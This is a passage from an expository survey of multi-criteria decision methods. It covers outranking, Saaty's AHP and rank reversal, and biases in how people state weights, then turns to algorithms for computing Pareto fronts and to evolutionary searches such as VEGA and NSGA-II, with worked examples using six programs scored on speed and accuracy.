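Suppose speed and accuracy have equal weights, half of the total weight is enough to outrank another program, and a loss of more than one point triggers the veto. D outranks C because it is faster and only one point less accurate. C does not outrank D because it is three points slower. B also outranks C, and D outranks E. B outranks F because it dominates F. Neither B nor D outranks the other. A does not outrank any program, and no program outranks A, so the developer has a shortlist of A, B and D.

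The method goes further than dominance without identifying which of the three is best. But the developer has to accept the thresholds, and a veto at two or more points would give a different shortlist. Outranking is also not always transitive. D outranks C, and C outranks F, which is two points slower and one point more accurate than C. But D does not outrank F, because D is two points less accurate than F.

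Weights in an outranking method are more like votes than exchange rates, because the first test ignores the size of each advantage. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, note that PROMETHEE, another outranking method, provides no guidance on how to set its weights.

### Saaty's pairwise comparisons and rank reversal

Thomas Saaty, an American mathematician, developed the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP) in the 1970s to derive weights from simple questions. The decision maker compares two criteria at a time on a scale from 1, for equally important, to 9, for extremely more important. The answers fill a table whose entry aᵢⱼ is the importance of criterion i relative to j, and the weights are the list w that solves

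Aw = λw

for the largest possible λ. If the answers are consistent, λ equals the number of criteria, and otherwise it is larger.

Suppose the developer considers speed twice as important as accuracy, accuracy twice as important as battery life, and speed five times as important as battery life. To be consistent, the last figure would have to be four. The weights are about 0.60, 0.28 and 0.13, and λ is 3.006, so the inconsistency is slight. The scale also limits the weights. Marttunen and colleagues report that no criterion can have a weight above 0.75 when there are four criteria, or above 0.5 when there are ten. With ten, the most extreme case is one criterion nine times as important as each of the other nine, which gives it a weight of 9/18.

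Saaty treated options in the same way. The decision maker compares them two at a time on each criterion, and the analyst scales the results to add up to 1. This scaling started a long dispute. Suppose only B and D are available, the two criteria have equal weights, and the comparisons match the ratios of the scores in the table. B gets 4/12 for speed and 7/11 for accuracy, an average of 0.485. D gets 0.515 and wins. Now add E:

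| Options compared | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.485 | 0.515 | – |
| B, D and E | 0.387 | 0.357 | 0.256 |

E comes last, but adding it moves B ahead of D, an effect called *rank reversal*. E is fast but inaccurate, so it raises the total for speed from 12 to 21 and the total for accuracy only from 11 to 12. Each point of speed therefore loses almost half its value, which hurts D because its score depends on speed. Arrow had objected to a similar effect in the points system that clubs use for elections.

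In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example in which the new option was a copy of an old one. They proposed scaling the best option on each criterion to 1 instead of making the shares add up to 1. D then leads B by 0.79 to 0.75 without E, and by 0.73 to 0.72 with it. With this scaling, a new option can cause a reversal only if it sets a new best score on some criterion.

Saaty and Luis Vargas replied in 1984 that rank reversal can be legitimate. A person may like a hat best until they see that the shop has dozens like it. Critics can answer that the person then cares about rarity, which should be one of the criteria. Saaty later added a version that scales scores by the best option, and kept the original for cases when the number of similar options matters. James Dyer argued in 1990 that the rankings were arbitrary because the weights had no fixed connection with the scaled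 scores. Patrick Harker and Vargas replied that Dyer was judging the method by the axioms of utility theory rather than by its own.

Dyer's criticism seems right for cases like B, D and E. A developer who calls speed and accuracy equally important has not agreed that a point of speed should lose value when a third program appears. The reply about rarity does not help, because nothing suggests the developer cares how many fast programs exist.

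Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, review several experiments in which the method's recommendations came close to what people chose or preferred. In one 2011 experiment, Alessio Ishizaka and colleagues asked 21 students at the University of Exeter to choose among five boxes of chocolates. But a method that matches people's choices from a fixed list can still change its ranking when options are added.

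### How people state weights

Methods that use weights all assume that people can state them. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested this, mostly with students and imaginary decisions, by checking whether the weights change when they should, and only then.

Splitting a criterion into parts should not change its total weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* by asking 256 graduate students at a business school in Aachen to evaluate a future job. Marttunen and colleagues list this experiment among five studies of splitting, all of which found that the weights changed. Splitting tends to raise a criterion's total weight when people weight all the detailed criteria side by side.

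This could easily change the developer's choice. With equal weights on speed and accuracy, D wins. But if someone splits accuracy into accuracy on text and accuracy on images, and the developer weights all three criteria equally, accuracy counts for two-thirds of the total. If each program scores the same on text as on images, A then wins by about 6.3 to 5.3.

One explanation is that people start from equal weights and do not adjust them enough. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* turns this explanation into a model for correcting the weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that researchers were drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. If half of a group gives a criterion 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, although nobody chose equal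 weights. The objection limits what averages can show about the cause of the bias, but it does not remove the practical risk. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested local residents and students on a real plan to regulate a lake and river. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias appeared even when people were instructed to avoid it.

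Weights should also change when the range of a criterion changes. Suppose adding a plan widens the gap between the cheapest and most expensive plans from €100,000 to €500,000. If every euro matters equally, the weight on cost should become five times as large relative to the others. In the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires, under both methods tested. Showing people the ranges reduces the error. Some methods do this, for example by asking how much it would be worth to move a criterion from its worst level to its best. Saaty's comparisons typically leave the ranges out.

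People also give too much weight to indirect measures. In a 1987 experiment by Gregory Fischer and colleagues, participants comparing ways to control pollution gave the level of emissions more weight than its effect on illness justified.

Sun and colleagues asked 336 people from six European countries to state trade-offs between criteria for a flat in two ways. Each person compared the other criteria with the one they considered most important, and also with the one they considered least important. Both ways should give the same weights, but the middle criterion's average weight was 0.27 when people compared against the most important criterion and 0.33 when they compared against the least important.

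One participant's answers show how such a gap arises. Rents ran from €1,500 down to €600, commutes from 15 km down to 5 km, and distances to the shops from 500 m down to 100 m. The participant thought that cutting the rent to €1,000 was worth as much as cutting the commute to 5 km, and that cutting the rent to €1,200 was worth as much as cutting the distance to the shops to 100 m. These two answers give weights of 0.60 for rent, 0.25 for commuting and 0.15 for shops. But the participant also thought that cutting the commute to 10 km was worth as much as cutting the distance to the shops to 100 m. If this answer replaces the first, the weights become 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

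To see whether this affects decisions, Sun and colleagues generated 100 sets of five flats, none of which dominated another, and ranked each set with both sets of weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings, so the two rankings disagreed on about one and a half of the ten pairs of flats. Combining both kinds of question gave rankings that correlated with the originals at 0.81 and 0.87. Sun and colleagues conclude that the combination reduces the bias. That is plausible, but a compromise between two rankings will usually be closer to each than they are to each other, and there are no true weights to compare it with.

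Marttunen and colleagues looked for such effects outside the laboratory, in 61 environmental and energy decisions. Analysts in these cases usually had people weight broad aims first and then divide each weight among detailed criteria. In 71 per cent of 103 sets of weights, criteria under the aim with the fewest criteria had a higher average weight than those under the aim with the most. If one aim has two criteria and another has five, and all seven matter equally, the second aim should get two and a half times the weight of the first, but people seem not to adjust for this. This is the opposite of the splitting effect, because a criterion here loses weight when its aim contains many others.

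On average, the lowest weight on a broad aim was 0.15 and the highest was 0.43, so people were not simply giving equal weights. In the cases that had both environmental and economic aims, the environmental ones averaged 0.38 and the economic ones 0.22. None of these figures proves an error on its own, because the people involved may have cared more about the environment, or about the aims with few parts. But the pattern matches the experiments, and it means whoever draws up the list of criteria can influence the result before anybody states a preference.

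### Learning preferences from choices

People find weights hard to state, so many analysts now ask them to choose between pairs of options and infer the weights from their choices. If the developer adds up weighted scores and prefers B to C, the weight on speed must be below 2/3. That rules out E, which needs a weight of at least 3/4 to win. A, B and D remain possible.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies this idea to people who evaluate the output of language models. It keeps every set of weights that fits a person's answers. If none fits, it records the conflict and falls back on dominance. Each of 80 evaluators answered at most four questions, and some set of weights fitted the answers of 78 of them. This is only weak evidence that the evaluators think in terms of weights, because so few answers are easy to fit. A person can also give conflicting answers without being careless.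 For example, no weights fit a developer who prefers C to both B and D, but C is a sensible choice for anyone who dislikes low scores.

Jiang and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the answers, and also use how long people take and where they look. Their model gives each option a value U between 0 and 1, and the probability that a person chooses x over y is

e^U(x) / (e^U(x) + e^U(y)).

The model also assumes that people decide faster when two options differ more in value. It starts by treating all value functions of a certain form as equally likely, then raises the probability of those that best explain the observed choices, decision times and gazes. In a laboratory test, 30 people chose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion. Jiang and colleagues report that combining the three kinds of data reproduced people's preferences better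 than using only one or two.

The extra data are useful partly because each choice gives the model little information. With values between 0 and 1, even the best possible contract has only about a 73 per cent chance of being chosen over the worst. But looking times are ambiguous, because a person may look at a price for a long time either because it matters a lot or because the small print is confusing.

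Other researchers have asked language models to supply the preferences. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) tests this for hospital scheduling, with software agents that play different stakeholders and state how important each objective is. The study compares decisions based on the agents' average weights with decisions that allow for uncertainty in those weights. The two differed in ten of sixteen comparisons for outpatient appointments and in five of six for an emergency department. When the agents discussed their scores, the differences between roles could disappear or reverse. Such agents might help an analyst prepare questions, but a hospital that used their weights would still need to ask its patients, because an agent that plays a patient has no stake in the waiting time.

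## Algorithms that compute the Pareto front, 1975 to the present

Many methods for choosing an efficient option start from a list of all the efficient ones. A developer can draw up this list by eye for six programs, but an online shop may sell a million products, and a road network may contain more routes than any computer could go through. Since 1975, computer scientists have developed algorithms that find the whole Pareto front, or a short list that provably comes close to it. Evolutionary search and other heuristics usually lack such a guarantee.

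### Sorting and scanning

The obvious algorithm compares every pair of options, which means about 500 billion comparisons for a million options. Emmerich and Deutz explain that for partial orders in general, no algorithm is faster in the worst case. If no option dominates another, an algorithm must compare every pair to confirm this.

Lists of scores have more structure than that, and with two criteria a much faster method exists:

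1. Sort the options from fastest to slowest. If two are equally fast, put the more accurate one first.
2. Go down the list and remember the best accuracy so far.
3. If an option beats that accuracy, it is efficient. Otherwise an earlier option dominates it or has the same scores.

Nothing further down the list can dominate an earlier option, because it is either slower or, at the same speed, no more accurate. For the six programs, the scan goes as follows:

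| Version | Speed | Accuracy | Best accuracy before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9 | 1 | – | efficient |
| D | 8 | 4 | 1 | efficient |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | efficient |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5 | efficient |
| F | 3 | 6 | 7 | dominated |
| A | 1 | 9 | 7 | efficient |

Sorting n options takes time proportional to n log n, and the scan takes n steps. For a million options, the sort takes about 20 million comparisons and the scan takes a million.

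With three criteria, the algorithm sorts by the first and scans as before, but instead of a single number it stores the two-criterion front of the other scores scanned so far. A balanced search tree, which can find an entry among n in about log n steps, holds this front, so the total time is still proportional to n log n.

H. T. Kung, Fabrizio Luccio and Franco Preparata proved in 1975 that any algorithm that finds the efficient options by comparing scores needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million options. Suppose that all the options are efficient and that two of them are neighbours in order of speed. If the algorithm never compared their speeds directly, swapping them would not change the result of any comparison it made, but one option would now dominate the other. The algorithm therefore has to compare every pair of neighbours, which establishes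 the complete order by speed. There are n! possible orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out no more than half of those that remain, which gives the bound of log₂(n!).

Algorithms can still be faster when the front is short. *Pareto Sums of Pareto Sets* (Funke, Hespe and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by David Kirkpatrick and Raimund Seidel that takes time proportional to n log k, where n is the number of options and k is the number that are efficient. The method divides the options into about k groups by speed and works through the groups in order. Because k is unknown at the start, it begins with a few large groups and splits them as it finds efficient options. If ten of a million options are efficient, log k is about 3, while log n is about 20.

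Information about the input can also help. *Instance and Universally Optimal Bounds for Imprecise Pareto Fronts* (2026) assumes that an analyst knows roughly where each option's scores lie and can look up the exact values. If the developer knew only that F's speed was between 2 and 3 and its accuracy between 5 and 6, B would dominate F anywhere in those ranges, so the developer would not need to measure F precisely. *Computing Planar Convex Hulls with a Promise* (2026) reduces the time for two criteria to n√(log n) when the input sequence satisfies a condition known in advance. *Tight Adaptive Bounds for Convex Hulls* (2025) proves that about n(1 + H) steps are necessary, where H is an entropy that is small for easy inputs, and that an existing algorithm is optimal up to a constant factor.

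### Kung, Luccio and Preparata's method for more criteria

For four or more criteria, Kung, Luccio and Preparata divided the problem into smaller ones:

1. Sort the options by the first criterion and split them into an upper and a lower half.
2. Apply the whole procedure to each half, to find the options that are efficient within it.
3. Keep all the survivors from the upper half. Nothing in the lower half can dominate them, because its scores on the first criterion are lower. (Ties need some extra care.)
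4. Remove every survivor from the lower half that an upper survivor dominates. The upper options are all better on the first criterion, so this step can ignore it.

With the six programs, the upper half is E, D and C, and the lower half is B, F and A. All three upper programs survive. In the lower half, B eliminates F. The best accuracy in the upper half is 5, and B and A both beat it, so they survive too.

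Most of the work is in step 4. When more than two criteria remain, the algorithm splits both groups at the lower group's median score on the next criterion. An option from the upper group that falls below the split cannot dominate one from the lower group that falls above it, so the algorithm skips those pairs. An option from the upper group that falls above the split beats every option from the lower group that falls below it on this criterion, so the algorithm can also ignore this criterion for those pairs. For pairs on the same side of the split, it repeats the procedure with the smaller groups. Once only two criteria are left, it can sort and scan.

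With d criteria, the method takes time proportional to n(log n)^(d−2), so each extra criterion multiplies the bound by log n. Chan, Larsen and Pătraşcu (2011) report in *Orthogonal Range Searching on the RAM, Revisited* that Harold Gabow, Jon Bentley and Robert Tarjan reduced this bound to n(log n)^(d−3) log log n in 1984. The 2011 paper removed the log log n factor with an algorithm that makes random choices. This algorithm was the first to handle four criteria in time proportional to n log n on average, whatever the input.

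These bounds become less useful as the number of criteria grows. With eight criteria and a million options, (log₂ n)⁵ is about 3 million, while comparing one option with every other takes only about a million comparisons. Constant factors aside, the bound therefore guarantees no advantage over the obvious algorithm. Some inputs are easier than the worst case, and *Multivariate analysis for Maxima in High Dimensions* (Barbay and Rojas, 2017) gives an algorithm for four or more criteria that takes advantage of this.

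### How many options are efficient

Suppose that n options have random scores, that the criteria are independent and that there are no ties. With two criteria, the i-th fastest option is efficient only if it is the most accurate of the i fastest. Each of those i options is equally likely to be the most accurate, so the probability is 1/i. The expected number of efficient options is therefore

Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

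which is about 7.5 for 1,000 options.

With three criteria, we sort by the first. The i-th option is efficient if it is on the two-criterion front of the first i options, judged by the other two scores. That front has Hᵢ members on average, so the probability is Hᵢ/i. Adding up H₁/1 + H₂/2 + … + Hₙ/n gives about 29 for 1,000 options. Repeating the argument gives the numbers for more criteria:

| Criteria | Expected number of efficient options out of 1,000 |
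|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

For a fixed number of criteria d, the front grows slowly with the number of options n, roughly in proportion to (ln n)^(d−1). But with ten criteria, more than three quarters of 1,000 options are on the front.

Real criteria are seldom independent. The front has fewer points than in the table if fast programs also tend to be accurate, and more if they tend to be less accurate. If speed and accuracy were independent, about 2.5 of six programs would be efficient on average, but five of the developer's six are.

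### Skyline queries

In 2001, database researchers proposed adding dominance to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A traveller who wants a cheap hotel near the beach could ask for the *skyline*, the researchers' name for the Pareto set. The traveller's favourite will be on it however they weigh price against distance, so they do not need to specify that weighting first.

But the skyline is only useful if it is short enough to read. If the traveller adds criteria such as room size, noise, breakfast and guest ratings, almost every hotel is better than each of the others in some respect. Chan, Jagadish and colleagues (2006) wrote that skylines with many criteria become "too numerous to offer any interesting insights". They proposed a looser test, in which one option *k-dominates* another if it is at least as good on some k criteria and better on at least one of those k. The smaller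 k is, the more options the test eliminates.

The k-dominance test can eliminate every option. Suppose three hotels score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) for price, location and quiet, with higher scores being better. With k = 2, the first beats the third, the third beats the second, and the second beats the first, so none is left. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with criteria in place of voters. Like majority voting, k-dominance ignores the size of each difference, so a hotel that is one euro cheaper and one metre closer to the beach can eliminate a much quieter one. The test shortens the list only by assuming that the traveller would accept any loss on the remaining criteria.

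### Fronts too long to list

Sorting and scanning require a list of options, but in many problems each option is a combination of smaller decisions. Suppose a hiker who wants high value and low weight can pack any combination of ten items, and that item i has both weight and value 2ⁱ, for i from 0 to 9. The 1,024 possible selections all have different total values, from 0 to 1,023. Since weight equals value, any selection with a higher value is also heavier, so all 1,024 are efficient. With 100 items, there would be about 10³⁰ efficient selections.

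The operations researcher Pierre Hansen showed in 1980 that the same problem can arise with routes. In one example, a chain of eleven junctions has two roads between each pair of neighbours. On stretch i, for i from 0 to 9, one road takes 2ⁱ minutes and is free, and the other takes no time but costs 2ⁱ euros. Every route from one end to the other has a time and a price that add up to 1,023, so no route dominates another, and there are again 1,024 routes.

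A simple algorithm finds the efficient routes. At each junction it keeps a list of the times and prices of the efficient ways to get there. It extends each of these along the next roads and deletes any that become dominated. Deleting them is safe because if one way of reaching a junction dominates another, it still does after both continue along the same road. If all times are whole numbers of minutes up to some maximum W, no list needs more than W + 1 entries, since only the cheapest route for each time matters. Hansen used this to find approximate fronts quickly, by rounding the numbers to keep the lists short.

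Papadimitriou and Yannakakis note in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* that, for routes and other basic network problems, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given point is on the front, even with two criteria. A fast algorithm for this question would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

### A short list that comes close

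Papadimitriou and Yannakakis were studying a program that retrieves records from websites, each with its own cost, delay and quality, and has to choose which sites to contact. In 2000 they proposed replacing the front with an *ε-approximate* one. This is a set of options such that, for every feasible option y, some member x of the set satisfies

(1 + ε) fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every criterion i.

If ε is 0.1, no feasible option y beats x by more than 10 per cent on any criterion. Where less is better, as with price, x may cost at most 10 per cent more than y. Scores must be positive because the definition uses ratios.

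They proved that a small set of this kind always exists:

1. Divide the scale for each criterion into steps, so that the top of each step is 1 + ε times the bottom. If scores run from 1 to 1,000 and ε is 0.1, this takes ln 1,000 / ln 1.1 steps, or about 73.
2. With two criteria, the steps form a grid of 73 × 73 = 5,329 boxes. Keep one efficient option from each box that contains any.
3. Take any feasible option. It is either efficient or dominated by an efficient option, which lies in some box. The option kept from that box is within a factor of 1.1 of it on both criteria.

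We can shrink the set further by keeping only the most accurate option in each of the 73 speed steps. Any other option in the same step is at most 1.1 times as fast and no more accurate, so 73 options are enough. In general, one criterion does not need steps, so d criteria need at most 73^(d−1) options. This limit is 73 for two criteria, 5,329 for three, and about 28 million for five.

The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the range of scores. The hiker with 100 items has about 10³⁰ efficient selections. Apart from the empty rucksack, their values range from 1 to about 10³⁰. About 730 of these selections are enough to come within 10 per cent of all the others.

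The list is short because the approximation ignores differences of up to 10 per cent on every criterion. That may be reasonable for the weight of a rucksack but not for the risk of an accident. The analyst can choose a smaller ε, but this makes the list longer.

### When a computer can find the short list

The grid argument proves that a short list exists but starts from the efficient options, which may be hard to find. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that, for a fixed number of criteria, a computer can build the list in *polynomial time* if and only if it can also do the following in polynomial time: given a target for each criterion, either find an option that meets all the targets or determine that no option exceeds all of them by a factor of 1 + ε. Polynomial time here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/ε.

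To build the list, the computer answers the question at every corner of a finer grid, with steps of about 5 per cent when ε is 0.1. For any feasible option y, some corner lies between one and two steps below y on every criterion. The computer cannot report failure at that corner, because y exceeds its targets by at least a full step. It therefore finds an option that meets the targets, and that option is at most two steps, or 10 per cent, worse than y on any criterion. Conversely, anyone who has the list can answer the question by searching it.

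Several standard problems pass this test for any fixed number of criteria, including finding shortest routes and finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network. If the criteria are linear and any mixture of feasible options is also feasible, as with Koopmans's workshop, a problem passes if it can be solved quickly for one criterion at a time.

For problems with separate yes-or-no decisions, a fast algorithm for each criterion does not guarantee a fast way to approximate the front. An algorithm can quickly find the cheapest set of links whose removal cuts a network in two, but with two kinds of cost, finding the approximate front is NP-hard. Another example is sending data from one computer to another along many short paths that share no links. Finding the largest number of paths, or the shortest path, is easy. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that a computer can also quickly build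 a list of solutions that comes within a factor of 2 of the front on both criteria. Below some fixed level of error, however, building the list becomes NP-hard.

Modern software can sometimes approximate the Pareto front even when doing so is computationally hard. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) deals with criteria that depend on chance. It turns each question about a grid of targets into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The options found at the edge of what is achievable come within a factor of 2 of every efficient option. This guarantee holds only if the solver handles every formula correctly, which may take a very long time because the solver's problem is itself NP-hard.

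### Smoothed analysis: why long fronts are rare

People who compute Pareto fronts often find them far shorter than the worst case, perhaps because the worst case requires very precise values. In the hiker example, if the most valuable of 100 items is worth 1, the least valuable is worth about 10⁻³⁰. Every value must be exact to that precision, because a small error would destroy the pattern.

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced *smoothed analysis* in 2001 to explain why the simplex algorithm is similarly fast in practice but very slow on specially built examples. An imaginary opponent chooses the worst input it can, and then small random errors alter the numbers. The analysis measures the algorithm's average performance over those errors.

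René Beier and Berthold Vöcking applied this to fronts in 2003. In their model, the opponent chooses the feasible selections of n items and their scores on one criterion, such as weight. For each item's value, it can choose only a probability distribution whose density never exceeds φ, such as the uniform distribution on an interval of length 1/φ. A larger φ lets the opponent set the values more precisely. Beier and Vöcking proved that the expected number of efficient selections is at most proportional to φn⁴, and in 2007 they and Heiko Röglin reduced this bound to φn².

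*Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (Moitra and O'Donnell, 2010) explains the main idea of the 2007 proof. Suppose item values lie between −1 and 1, so that totals lie between −n and n.

1. Cut the range of totals into 2n/δ intervals of width δ, so narrow that two selections almost never fall into the same one. The task is then to bound the chance that a given interval contains an efficient selection.
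2. Let x be an efficient selection, and let y be the next one up in value, which is also heavier. They must differ in some item j. Suppose x contains j and y does not.
3. Now imagine that we know every value except that of j. We can still identify y, since it is the lightest selection without j whose total is above the interval. We can also identify x, since it is the most valuable selection with j that is lighter than y. The unknown value adds the same amount to all selections with j, so it does not affect which of them is the most valuable.
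4. So only one selection can be the x for this interval and this item. Its total is a known number plus the value of j, and the chance that this falls into an interval of width δ is at most φδ.
5. Multiplying n items by 2n/δ intervals by φδ gives 2φn². A similar argument covers the case in which y contains j and x does not.

Moitra and O'Donnell's formula gives a limit of 8φn² for two criteria. With 100 items and random values within intervals of length 0.01, φ is 100 and the limit is 8 million, compared with about 10³⁰ in the worst case.

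The result also explains why some algorithms that list efficient options are fast. In the knapsack problem, the hiker wants the most valuable selection within a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, but in 1969 George Nemhauser and Z. Ullmann gave an algorithm that considers one item at a time, keeps only the selections that are efficient so far, and then picks the most valuable one within the limit. Its running time depends on how many selections it keeps, so it is polynomial on average in Beier and Vöcking's model.

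Röglin and Teng proved in 2009 that the expected size of the Pareto front is polynomial for any fixed number of criteria, but their bound for four criteria was about n⁹⁷. For fixed φ, Moitra and O'Donnell reduced the bound to n^(2d) for d + 1 criteria, which is n⁶ for four. In *Improved Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization* (2011), Brunsch and Röglin tightened the dependence on φ to φ^d for the usual kinds of random error, where all errors in a range are equally likely or large errors are less likely than small ones. They compare this with a lower bound of about n^(d−1.5)φ^d, which leaves a gap in the exponent of n.

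Brunsch and Röglin also dealt with a weakness of the model. Its random errors turn every zero into some other number, but zeros are often exact, as with the toll on a free road. They proved that the expected size of the front is still polynomial when zeros stay zero, though with much larger exponents.

These results show that exponentially long fronts are unlikely when the numbers contain independent errors, but the fronts can still be too long for a person to read. Beier and Vöcking found that with two criteria, the expected number of solutions on the front can grow in proportion to n², even when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

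### Combining fronts

Algorithms often solve a problem in parts and then combine the fronts. Suppose the first leg of a journey takes 10 minutes and costs €8, or takes 20 minutes and costs €5. The second leg takes 10 minutes and costs €8, or takes 15 minutes and costs €2. Each option is efficient for its own leg. But the slow option followed by the fast one takes 30 minutes and costs €13, which is worse on both criteria than the fast option followed by the slow one, at 25 minutes and €10. The algorithm therefore has to add each option in one front to each option in the other and remove the dominated totals. The remaining totals are called the *Pareto sum* of the two fronts.

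Adding every point of one front to every point of another gives n² sums if each front has n points. Navigation software computes these sums many times because it stores shortcuts between distant junctions, each with its own front of times and costs. Funke and colleagues developed algorithms that avoid storing all the sums. One takes time proportional to n log n + nk, where k is the number of points in the result, and another takes time proportional to n² log n regardless of k. On generated data and real road networks, their algorithms were up to a hundred times faster than earlier ones. *Improved Dominance Filtering for Unions and Minkowski Sums of Pareto Sets* (2025) extends this filtering of dominated points to more criteria.

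If every point on both fronts is a corner that optimizes some weighted sum of the objectives, an algorithm can compute the Pareto sum in time proportional to n. For fronts in general, Funke and colleagues proved that an algorithm taking much less than n² time would also solve a well-studied problem about combining lists of numbers faster than most researchers think possible. This holds even when the Pareto sum has only about 2n points.

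In *Approximating Pareto Sum via Bounded Monotone Min-Plus Convolution*, Gokaj, Künnemann and colleagues (2026) avoid this barrier by accepting a small error. They divide all scores by a number t, round them down, combine the rounded fronts with a fast algorithm for whole numbers, then map the result back to the original points. Rounding changes each of the two scores in a sum by less than t, so the result is off by at most 2t. If the largest score is W and the permitted error is εW, the running time is roughly proportional to n + (1/ε)^1.5. On generated fronts with a million points and scores up to 2 million, allowing an error of 20 made the computation up to a thousand times faster.

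Unlike Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, they limit the error to a fixed amount rather than a percentage. A percentage works badly for routes that cost almost nothing, because no toll, however small, is within 10 per cent of zero. Drivers may also find a fixed limit easier to understand, such as a route taking at most two minutes longer than necessary.

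## Evolutionary search for the Pareto front, 1985 to the present

Algorithms with guarantees require some information about the problem, such as a full list of the options or a quick way to check whether a set of targets can be met. An engineer tuning a jet engine's controller may have neither, only a program that simulates the engine and scores how well each setting performs. Since 1985, computer scientists have tackled such problems with *evolutionary algorithms*, which search by trial and error and loosely imitate natural selection. These algorithms need only the scores, but they seldom guarantee how close they will get to the front.

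An evolutionary algorithm keeps a *population* of candidate options, often about a hundred. In each round, or *generation*, it selects some of the better candidates as parents, then makes new candidates by combining parts of two parents (*crossover*) and making small random changes (*mutation*). If a candidate is a list of ten engine settings, a child might take the first four from one parent and the last six from the other.

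Most scalarization methods return one efficient option per run, so the engineer has to run them again for each new set of weights. In *Multiobjective Optimization Using Nondominated Sorting in Genetic Algorithms* (1994), Srinivas and Deb considered genetic algorithms well suited to the problem because a population can hold many efficient options at once. Crossover can also help, because combining two options from different parts of the front may produce one that lies between them.

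### VEGA and its drift towards specialists

In 1985, David Schaffer published the first practical algorithm of this kind, the *vector evaluated genetic algorithm* (VEGA). In *Multi-Objective Learning via Genetic Algorithms* (1985), Schaffer and Grefenstette reported that a genetic algorithm with separate feedback on several aspects of performance solved a pattern-recognition task that the ordinary version could not.

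With speed and accuracy as the two criteria, VEGA selects half of the parents by speed and half by accuracy. In each half, a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to its score on that criterion. VEGA then shuffles the parents together and applies crossover and mutation.

Suppose the population consists of equal numbers of B (4, 7), C (5, 5) and D (8, 4). C gets 5/17 of the places for speed and 5/16 of those for accuracy, or about 30 per cent overall, while B gets 34 per cent and D gets 36. Under selection alone, C's expected share keeps shrinking, although nothing dominates it. Eventually only B, the more accurate program, and D, the faster one, remain.

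In *Genetic Algorithms for Multiobjective Optimization* (1993), Fonseca and Fleming explain the cause, which Richardson and colleagues had noticed in 1989. Shuffling the two groups together amounts to selecting by a weighted sum, here with weights of 1/17 and 1/16. The weights change with the population. As fast programs multiply, each point of speed counts for less, which protects the accurate programs from dying out. But no choice of weights gives the highest score to an option in a dent in the front, so where the front has one, the population tends to split into specialists, each strong on one criterion.

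Schaffer had expected this and tried two remedies. One took a little reproductive success from dominated candidates and shared it among the nondominated ones. When very few candidates were nondominated, each got such a large bonus that it took over the population. The other remedy paired each randomly chosen parent with the candidate whose scores differed most from its own, but this often matched a good candidate with a mediocre one, and Schaffer found that random pairing worked much better. *Package org.moeaframework.algorithm*, part of the documentation for the MOEA Framework software library, still includes VEGA for its historical importance but advises against using it.

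### Ranking by dominance

In a 1989 textbook, David Goldberg proposed ranking candidates by dominance instead. The algorithm gives the best rank to every candidate that no other candidate dominates, sets these aside, gives the next rank to those that are now nondominated, and repeats until all are ranked. An efficient candidate in a dent then ranks as high as any other efficient one. Goldberg also suggested penalising candidates that are too close together, to keep the population from gathering in one place.

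Srinivas and Deb followed Goldberg's scheme closely in their *nondominated sorting genetic algorithm*, NSGA. Fonseca and Fleming instead gave each candidate a rank of one plus the number of candidates that dominate it. Both schemes rank A to E first and F second. If we add a program with scores (2, 5), Goldberg's scheme ranks it third, because only F still dominates it after A to E are removed. Fonseca and Fleming's scheme ranks it fourth, because B, C and F all dominate it.

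Fonseca and Fleming also let the decision maker guide the search. They tuned a controller for a simulated Pegasus jet engine on four criteria and set a goal for each. For example, the engine had to complete 70 per cent of a change in output within 0.59 seconds, and overshoot the new level by no more than 10 per cent. Their algorithm compares candidates mainly on the goals they miss, so a candidate that responds faster can beat one with less overshoot if its own overshoot stays within the limit. This ranks some pairs that dominance leaves unranked, and the engineer can tighten the goals during the search after learning what is possible.

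### NSGA-II

*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, which corrected three faults in NSGA: sorting was slow, the algorithm could lose good candidates between generations, and the user had to decide how close two candidates could be before they counted as crowded. In the paper's tests on difficult problems, NSGA-II usually came closer to the true front than two rival algorithms, PAES and SPEA, and covered it better. Emmerich and Deutz say it is probably the most commonly used algorithm of its kind.

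With a population of N, each generation goes as follows:

1. Make N children from the N parents and put all 2N candidates together, so that a good parent can survive its children.
2. Sort the candidates into successive fronts, as Goldberg proposed. To do this quickly, the algorithm counts how many candidates dominate each one and lists those that it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front. Removing them lowers the counts of the rest, and those that reach zero form the next front.
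3. Fill the N places in the next generation one front at a time, until a front is too large for the places that remain.
4. From that front, take the candidates with the most space around them.

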